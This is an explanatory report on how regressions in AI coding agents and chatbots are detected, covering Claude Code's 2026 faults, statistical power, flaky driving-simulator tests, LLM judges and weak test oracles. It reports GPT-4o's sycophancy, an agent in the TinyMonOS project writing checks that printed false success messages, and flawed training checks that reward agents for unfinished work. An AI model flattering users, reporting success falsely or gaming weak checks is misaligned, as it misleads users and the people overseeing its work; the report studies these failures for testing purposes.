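The 2026 problems came from the software around the models, mainly Claude Code's harness. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen.

On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change meant to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. It also caches a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next message cheaper. After a long pause the cache expires and the system has to process everything again. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour.

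A bug caused the deletion to repeat on every later turn. Suppose the model's reasoning in the morning includes the conclusion that a file must not be renamed, because another program reads it. The user takes a lunch break, then asks for some tidying up. On each turn from then on, Claude Code keeps only the latest block of reasoning, so the model still has access to the file but not to the reason for keeping its name. Users reported that Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, and Anthropic believes this is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

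Anthropic made the last change on 16 April, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, a model that tended to write at length. It added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the earlier Opus 4.6, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

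The 3% drop is modest evidence on its own. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks, and a company that runs many evaluations should expect a few to show a drop by chance. The drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Withdrawing a sentence also has little downside, so it was reasonable to act without stronger proof.

### Whether the lower default was a failure

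Claude Code worked as intended when it used medium effort. Anthropic had tested the setting and found that it gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. A notice in the program announced the change, and users could switch back to high effort.

Many users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium, perhaps because they were satisfied with it or because people rarely change a default. On 7 April the company restored high effort as the default and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

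The change lowered answer quality. Anthropic's tests detected this before release but could not show how much quality users would give up for speed. The new default was probably better for someone fixing a typo, but it was worse for someone hunting for a subtle bug. The decision can count as a failure for people who needed the better answers and didn't know the setting had changed. It was a bad product choice, so engineers looking for a coding mistake would have found none.

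Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is defensible only if "models" means the trained networks, because the company knowingly lowered the default quality of Claude Code's output. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* quotes a commenter who thought Anthropic made the caching change to cut its own costs and used shorter waits as an excuse. Anthropic could have had both motives, since reprocessing a long conversation is slow and expensive.

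### How many tasks a test needs

Small drops are hard to detect even when the test covers the right thing. Suppose the old version of an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and the new one on 77%. A tester gives each version its own random sample of n tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop (the test's *power*) at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

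p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 tasks for each version. With 500 tasks each, the tester would have about a one in five chance of detecting the drop.

A fault is much harder to detect in an average when it affects few requests. Suppose requests normally succeed 80% of the time, but only 40% of the time when sent to the wrong servers. The table applies the same formula to the two shares of misrouted requests that Anthropic reported.

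| Comparison | Success rates | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service against 0.8% of requests misrouted | 80% and 79.7% | about 250,000 |
| Normal service against 16% misrouted | 80% and 73.6% | about 680 |
| Right servers against wrong servers | 80% and 40% | about 20 |

The first and last rows describe the same fault. Running twenty tasks on each kind of server would expose it, but only if the tester thinks to compare the servers.

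Testers can also use fewer tasks by giving both versions the same ones. In this *paired comparison*, only tasks that one version passes and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose 5% of tasks are passed only by the old version and 2% only by the new one. The drop is again three points, but about 600 tasks are now enough to detect it, because differences in difficulty between two samples no longer add noise. More tasks are needed if the agent often passes a task on one run and fails it on the next.

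Outsiders have also tried to monitor quality. In early 2026, qwesr123 reported in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that an independent tracker had found a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month on SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of programming tasks. If such a tracker ran 50 tasks a day and the agent normally passed 80%, a single day's result could easily be 11 percentage points too high or too low. A month of results is far more precise, but users get worse answers during that month before the drop is confirmed.

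### What tests and staff use left out

In 2025, Anthropic relied on benchmarks that proved too noisy. Larger samples would not have exposed all of these faults, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, as Anthropic points out. For example, an agent that writes a syntax error may run its program, see the error message and correct the line. The benchmark then counts a success, even though the user has waited longer and perhaps paid for more tokens.

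The caching bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Staff also used different versions of Claude Code than the public did. An internal experiment and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning made the bug hard to reproduce, even when engineers tested the public version.

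Anthropic described long idle sessions as a corner case. In a blog post with the same title as the company's account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) reported having 11 such sessions open and estimated spending more time in them than in new ones. A situation that is rare in a test suite can be routine for a heavy user.

Anthropic later used its own models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when it had all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one bug that the engineers already knew about, and a useful reviewer must also avoid raising too many false alarms.

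In a *gradual rollout*, a company releases a change to a small group of users first and compares them with everyone else over the same days. This separates the effect of the change from anything that affects all users, such as harder tasks at the end of a term. Anthropic already released changes this way in 2025, but the first group can be too small to reveal a fault. If 1% of traffic gets a new version and the fault affects 0.8% of that traffic, only eight in every 100,000 requests show it. The company also has to wait long enough before expanding the release, because a fault can grow later. The routing fault grew more than three weeks after it began, when Anthropic changed something else.

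After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live servers. Such tests could have caught the misrouted requests, but if they sent questions straight to the models, they would have missed the 2026 faults, which were in Claude Code. To find the caching bug, a test would have had to open a real session, leave it idle for an hour and then resume work. Anthropic has since promised to run broader tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions, release changes that might lower quality more slowly, and have more of its staff use the public version.

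OpenAI's investigation of Codex, described in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), is a good example of checking parts of a live system separately. The team tested each type of hardware and found slightly worse results on some older machines. It also looked at which conditions made users less likely to return, which gave some support to the same conclusion. The team removed those machines and moved all OpenAI staff to the set-up that customers used.

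### User reports as a test oracle

Users eventually exposed the problems that the tests had missed. They try far more situations than any test suite covers, including long pauses and unusual projects. Anthropic credits people who sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted examples that others could reproduce.

But complaints rarely identify a cause. In August 2025, early reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's change to its servers. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not chosen to share. OpenAI's Codex team made reports more useful by linking each one to the exact conversation and hardware involved. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

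Some users collected better evidence than general impressions. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic did not confirm every detail, and a change in the work people gave the agent could produce a similar pattern. Still, engineers can check counts of what the agent did before each edit.

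User reports also depend on someone watching. A commenter quoted by InfoQ noted that a person working with the agent can see a drop in quality and correct it, while an automated process may continue for several tasks before anyone notices.

### When users' ratings favoured the worse version

Users can also approve of a change that makes a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers pleased people at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

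OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, and they seemed to like it. Its other tests also had good results, though none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly wrong, but the company chose to rely on the favourable numbers and released the update. It finished the release on 25 April, recognised the problem by 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

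The update's training added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this may have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company also used such ratings to judge the update before release, so the test partly measured what training had encouraged. A user can rate an agreeable answer highly, then realise a week later that it was bad advice.

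OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, so a test based on it could have failed the update even though users liked it. Users' ratings of GPT-4o recorded whether they liked a reply, while users' complaints about Claude came mostly from people trying to finish a piece of work, who could see whether it succeeded. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says it will block a release over such behaviour even when the ratings are good.

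### Telling a regression from an impression

Users complain of a decline after many releases, and some would complain even if nothing had changed. If an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a million people each give it five tasks on the same day, about 320 of them will see it fail all five. A few posts from those people could look like evidence of a sudden drop in quality. People also tend to give a model harder work once it has impressed them.

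Users can get worse results even when the software has not changed. Tibo reports that more Codex sessions were replacing long conversations with summaries over time, and that results got worse with each summary in a session. A user whose conversations grew longer would get worse answers from the same version because the use had changed, as with dataset shift in the hospital. The investigation found several small faults but no single large cause for the complaints of 2025. One fault made the model switch languages mid-sentence and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

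The most convincing way to confirm a drop in quality is to find a change, show that results on the same tasks are worse with it than without it, and see the drop disappear when the change is undone. Anthropic's test of the length instruction came close. Its evidence for the compiler fault was good for Haiku 3.5, where engineers observed the fault, but much weaker for Sonnet 4, where they did not. Complaints can help if they include something that others can check. A user on OpenAI's forum described a gradual decline in GPT-5.6 followed by a "cliff", which is hard to test. The same user also reported an apparent new cutoff after 25 or 26 minutes on long tasks, which anyone with a log could look for.

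The complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 included both confirmed faults and suspicions. Within days of the model's release, users said that its quality had dropped. On 12 September, the Chinese news report 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) relayed an update from Tibo, who leads Codex, on three problems that the team had fixed:

- Some sets of instructions written for older models came into use too often, or stopped Astra from checking its own work.
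- An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make it stop early or reply to old messages. This affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users.
- Some wrongly configured servers measurably lowered quality for a small share of traffic.

The complaints continued. On 15 September, 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) reported that users in China suspected OpenAI of passing their requests to weaker models. They shared a web page meant to detect this by asking the model for random numbers, since each model tends to favour certain ones. Even if the page works, it only identifies the model and doesn't measure the quality of its answers. Astra might pass while running on a badly configured server, and a harmless change to its instructions might alter its choice of numbers and raise a false alarm.

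OpenAI's fixes show that some users had grounds for complaint but don't confirm the suspicion about weaker models. OpenAI could check that suspicion against its records of which model answered each request. Users could give Astra the same tasks on the same days from accounts in China and elsewhere, then compare the success rates. A large gap would justify the complaint about quality, but it wouldn't show whether a weaker model or a misconfigured server caused the gap.

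## How the definition of failure changes what testing studies find

Two success rates are comparable only if failures are counted the same way, and testing studies often count them differently. One study of driving software may count every collision, while another counts only those the car could have avoided. A tool that searches for failures may also find the same weakness fifty times and report fifty failures. The results can then differ even if the software behaved identically.

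### Which failures researchers study

In *Testing machine learning based systems*, Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) reviewed 70 studies on testing software with learned components. Of these, 64% tested a model alone and 27% tested a whole system, such as a simulated car. Misclassification was among the most common definitions of failure. Ten studies counted collisions as failures, and five counted steering angles too far from the expected angle.

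Misclassifications and collisions are easy to detect, because testers can compare a classifier's output with a label and a simulator records every collision automatically. Judging whether a car drove considerately is harder because it requires agreed thresholds or human raters, and only four of the 70 studies involved people in their evaluation.

This supports the idea that researchers mostly study failures that are easy to check, but ease may not be the only reason. Collisions are also the most serious outcome of a simulated drive, and misclassification is the obvious failure for the image classifiers that much early research used. The review's database search dates from February 2019, and driving researchers have since tested for broken traffic laws, discomfort and needless caution.

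Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 researchers and practitioners, who wanted more comprehensive criteria for judging a drive. The sample may not be typical, because 5,200 emails produced only 206 responses, of which the study used 90. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, note that tests rarely include traffic lights or road signs, and that most put a single automated car among vehicles that follow a simple script. In one of the paper's examples, an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle, but two automated cars given the same starting points and destinations collide because each reacts to the other. A study that used only scripted traffic would miss this failure.

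Research on test oracles built with language models mostly covers ordinary programs. Of the 83 studies reviewed in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, 54 dealt with general-purpose software and only two with automated driving. The review excluded tests of language models themselves, so its figures don't show how researchers test chatbots.

### One weakness, hundreds of failures

A search tool that has found a crash can often find nearly the same one again by moving another vehicle half a metre. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) describe a way to discard unfair crashes, remove duplicates and group the rest. They tested two driving programs on a simulated two-lane highway with one other vehicle, whose controller they had trained to cause collisions.

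Dynasto first checks whether the adversary left enough room. If it cuts in or brakes ahead of the car under test, the smallest fair gap in metres is

gap = (v₁² − v₂²) / (2 × 5) + 0.2 × v₁ + 5

Here v₁ is the speed of the car under test and v₂ that of the adversary, in metres per second. The formula assumes that both can brake at 5 m/s² and that the software reacts in 0.2 seconds, and it adds a 5-metre margin. If both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, the gap is 0 + 5 + 5 = 10 metres. If the adversary travels at 20 m/s instead, the gap is 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres. A collision after a cut-in 20 metres ahead therefore counts as the software's failure in the first case but not in the second.

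The number of failures counted depends on these assumptions. With a reaction time of one second, the first gap would be 30 metres, and the same collision would no longer count. Dynasto also discards crashes in which the adversary accelerates into the car from behind. Kim and colleagues, who built DriveFuzz, instead listed a failure to evade such a vehicle as a bug.

To remove duplicates, the tool compares the vehicles' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before each crash. If two crashes are similar enough, it counts them as one. The researchers set the threshold for similarity using about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand.

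The remaining crashes may still follow the same pattern, so Dynasto turns each one into a list of event codes. In the list 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999, the adversary cuts in (6), then brakes ahead of the car (7), and the vehicles collide (999). A crash coded 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 7, 999 differs by one code. The tool counts how many codes it must insert, delete or replace to turn one list into another. It then links each crash to its closest matches and looks for groups of crashes with many links to one another. This reduced roughly 200 unique failures per driving program to about 12 groups.

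Counting groups instead of unique failures also changed a comparison within the study. Dynasto replays the adversary's successful moves from different starting positions and speeds, which it can choose with a genetic algorithm or at random. On one of the two driving programs, the genetic algorithm found 31% more unique failures than random choice, but only slightly more groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer looking for new kinds of crash would therefore have much less reason to prefer the genetic algorithm.

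Finding 12 groups doesn't mean a developer needs to make 12 repairs, because each group is a pattern of traffic rather than a fault. A program that brakes too late may crash both after a cut-in and behind a vehicle that slows down, which would put one fault in two groups. The number of groups also depends on settings that the researchers tuned by hand.

The number of simulations needed to find failures also matters. When Naziri and Stocco selected risky moments only by how close the vehicles were, they sometimes got more collisions in total than with Foresee's risk ranking. But Foresee achieved comparable or better results with far fewer simulations.

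### Two test generators, three counts

Suppose two test generators each produce 50 drives for the same software. Generator A surrounds the car with reckless drivers, and Generator B varies the roads and starting positions.

| What counts as a failure | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 30 | 12 |
| A collision the car could have avoided | 10 | 9 |
| A distinct pattern of avoidable collision | 2 | 6 |

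Generator A looks far better than generator B if every collision counts as a failure. The two are about level on avoidable collisions, and B is clearly ahead on distinct patterns. B is the better choice for a developer who wants to know what to repair, although A would look like the better choice in a paper that reported only collisions.

The more useful counts also take more work. The second row requires establishing whether a safe response existed in each of the 42 collisions, and the third requires deciding when two crashes are the same.

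### When the same test passes and fails

A test is *flaky* if it passes on some runs and fails on others although nobody has changed the test or the software. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined two widely used driving simulators in five set-ups and found that flaky tests were common and could significantly affect the results. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that about a third of the driving scenarios Osikowicz and co-authors ran in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. The causes included bugs in the simulator and the software that draws its images.

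The share of flaky tests also depends on the definition of failure, ranging from 1% to 5% in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022). A likely reason is that small variations matter most near a limit. A car that usually comes within a centimetre of the permitted distance from the lane's edge will exceed the limit on some runs and not on others.

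That project dropped its flaky tests, which is reasonable if the simulator causes the variation. But the system under test can also vary. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a mobile robot that may carry out different sequences of actions when given the same instruction in the same surroundings. The robot's owner would experience that variation, so dropping the tests would hide a real problem. Replaying a recorded series of commands can help find the source. If identical commands lead to different movements, the simulator is at least partly responsible.

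One run of a flaky test isn't enough to determine whether the software passes, so testers have to estimate the probability of failure instead. Suppose a simulated car crashes in 20% of runs of some scenario. One run will probably pass, and ten runs will all pass about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A tester needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes on average, so 14 runs would take three hours. To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 runs without a crash, or 65 hours for one scenario.

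Search tools make the problem worse because they try many scenarios and keep the ones that fail. If 1,000 scenarios each have a 2% chance of a crash, the tool will report about 20 failures. Running those scenarios again would produce less than one crash on average. A study that counts failures from the first run will report about 20, while one that counts only repeated failures may report none, even though a 2% chance of crashing could be unacceptable.

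Flaky tests also make it harder to find the cause of a failure. In delta debugging, a tester removes parts of a failing test to find which ones are needed to trigger the failure. Suppose a crash requires a pedestrian but not rain, and happens in 70% of runs with the pedestrian present. If the tester removes the rain and runs the test once, there is a 30% chance of no crash, in which case the tester may wrongly conclude that the rain was necessary.

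### Checking a model judge against people

Developers who use a language model to judge outputs also have to account for the judge's errors. They need to know what its judgments are based on, because an unwritten standard is hard to contest. A language model judged the output in 22 of the 83 studies in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*. Its judgments were based mainly on a written specification in eight of these studies and on the model's own knowledge in nine.

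To check a judge, people label a sample of replies without seeing its verdicts, and the developer compares the two sets. The share of matching verdicts can be misleading when failures are rare. If 10% of replies are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

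For the judge that passes everything, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.9, so kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1. Kappa doesn't show which way the judge errs, so the developer should also measure what share of the bad replies the judge catches and what share of the good ones it wrongly flags. People also disagree with each other, and a judge is unlikely to match them better than they match one another.

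The sample also has to represent the replies that the judge passed. The review's own screening is an example, though its model sorted papers rather than testing software. Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 papers, keeping 178 and rejecting 2,067. Two people then checked all 178 kept papers but only 207 of the rejected ones. They agreed with each other on 90.4% of their decisions about which papers to keep (κ = 0.79).

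The model kept 114 of the 115 papers that people decided to keep, or 99.1%. But people checked only a tenth of the papers it rejected, so the one missed paper they found there stands for about ten in the full set. That lowers the estimate to 114 of 124, or about 92%. The review projects about nine further missed papers but reports that there could be as many as 50. A developer who mostly checks the replies that a judge has flagged will overestimate the share of failures the judge catches in the same way.

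Model judges make some systematic errors. They tend to rate longer answers and text that resembles their own more highly, and when comparing two replies they may rate whichever comes first more highly. Testers can detect the effect of order by swapping the replies, and the effect of length by adding harmless padding. The effect of resemblance is harder to isolate. Using a judge from another developer reduces the risk, but people should still check its verdicts separately for each system being compared.

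### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

Once the developer knows the judge's error rates, a short calculation can correct the failure rate it reports. Let r be the true failure rate, s the share of true failures that the judge catches and f the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. The observed failure rate q is then

q = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Solving for r gives

r = (q − f) / (s − f)

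Suppose a judge flags 10% of a chatbot's replies, catches 80% of true failures and wrongly flags 5% of good replies. The corrected failure rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 67 would be true failures, and the judge would flag 53 of them. It would also flag 47 of the 933 good replies, so nearly half of the 100 flagged replies would be good.

The correction can change how large an improvement looks. If a new version lowers the observed failure rate from 10% to 7%, failures seem to have fallen by 30%, but the corrected rate falls from 6.7% to 2.7%, a drop of 60%.

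The corrected failure rate is accurate only if the estimates of s and f are accurate. If people checked 100 good replies and found that the judge had wrongly flagged five, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. At 2%, the corrected failure rate would be 10.3%. At 10%, it would be zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag. A developer who wants a precise failure rate therefore needs people to label many replies, even though the judge was meant to reduce that work.

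A correction for the judge's errors on one system may also be wrong for another. Suppose two chatbots both fail 10% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of good replies from each. It detects 80% of the first chatbot's failures but only 60% of the second's, because it tends to rate the second's writing style highly. The observed failure rates would be 12.5% and 10.5%, so the second chatbot would look better. Correcting both with the first chatbot's error rates would give 10% and 7.3%, so the second would still look better.

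### Oracles that pass broken software

The most direct way to test an oracle is to plant faults in working software and see whether the oracle detects them. Of the 83 studies reviewed in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, only 13 did this, while 52 compared the new oracle with one already known to be right. This choice matters because an oracle can be correct but too weak to detect faults. Weak or missing oracles were reported in 38 studies, and oracles so strict that they rejected correct behaviour in 11.

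An oracle for a program that identifies leap years might check that every year the program labels a leap year is divisible by four. All leap years are, so the oracle never rejects a correct program. But if someone deletes the rule for century years, the program wrongly labels 1900 a leap year, and the oracle still passes the program because 1900 is divisible by four.

When an AI agent writes both the software and its tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. In the operating system described in *TinyMonOS*, 45 of the 113 product defects produced no error message. One made every typed "b" act as a backspace, and a test that started the whole system caught it by comparing the text output with the expected output.

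Some of the agent's checks could not fail. The test runner skipped one program because the agent had not recorded an expected result for it, and other commands printed "IDENTICAL" even after an earlier step had failed. No other test exposed these faults. The agent found the false success messages by noticing an error on the line above. This was one project with one model, so it can't show how often agents write faulty tests. Such faults can be prevented by having scripts report success only if every step has succeeded and treat a missing result as a failure.

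Faulty oracles can do more lasting damage in training, because a model learns to do whatever the oracle rewards. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined TMax, a collection of artificial tasks for training agents that use the command line. More than 60% of the tasks had at least one quality problem, such as a weak check or one that didn't match the instructions. An agent training on such a task can be rewarded for work it hasn't done or get no reward for completing the task.

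Yao and colleagues removed the flawed tasks and those that GPT-5.4 failed on both attempts. They also added a penalty for agents that repeat themselves without making progress. Training on the remaining tasks, fewer than 30% of the original collection, improved the agents' scores more than training on the full collection had. The gains were 106% larger on average on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. These figures combine the effects of better tasks and the new penalty, but they suggest that a small set of tasks with sound checks can train agents better than a large set without them.

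The 60% figure also comes from an imperfect oracle. The filter assessed the tasks without running them, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss flawed tasks and flag sound ones. If it caught 90% of the flawed tasks and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound ones, an observed rate of 60% would mean that about 57% were flawed. If it instead wrongly flagged 40% of the sound ones, the true share would be 40%.
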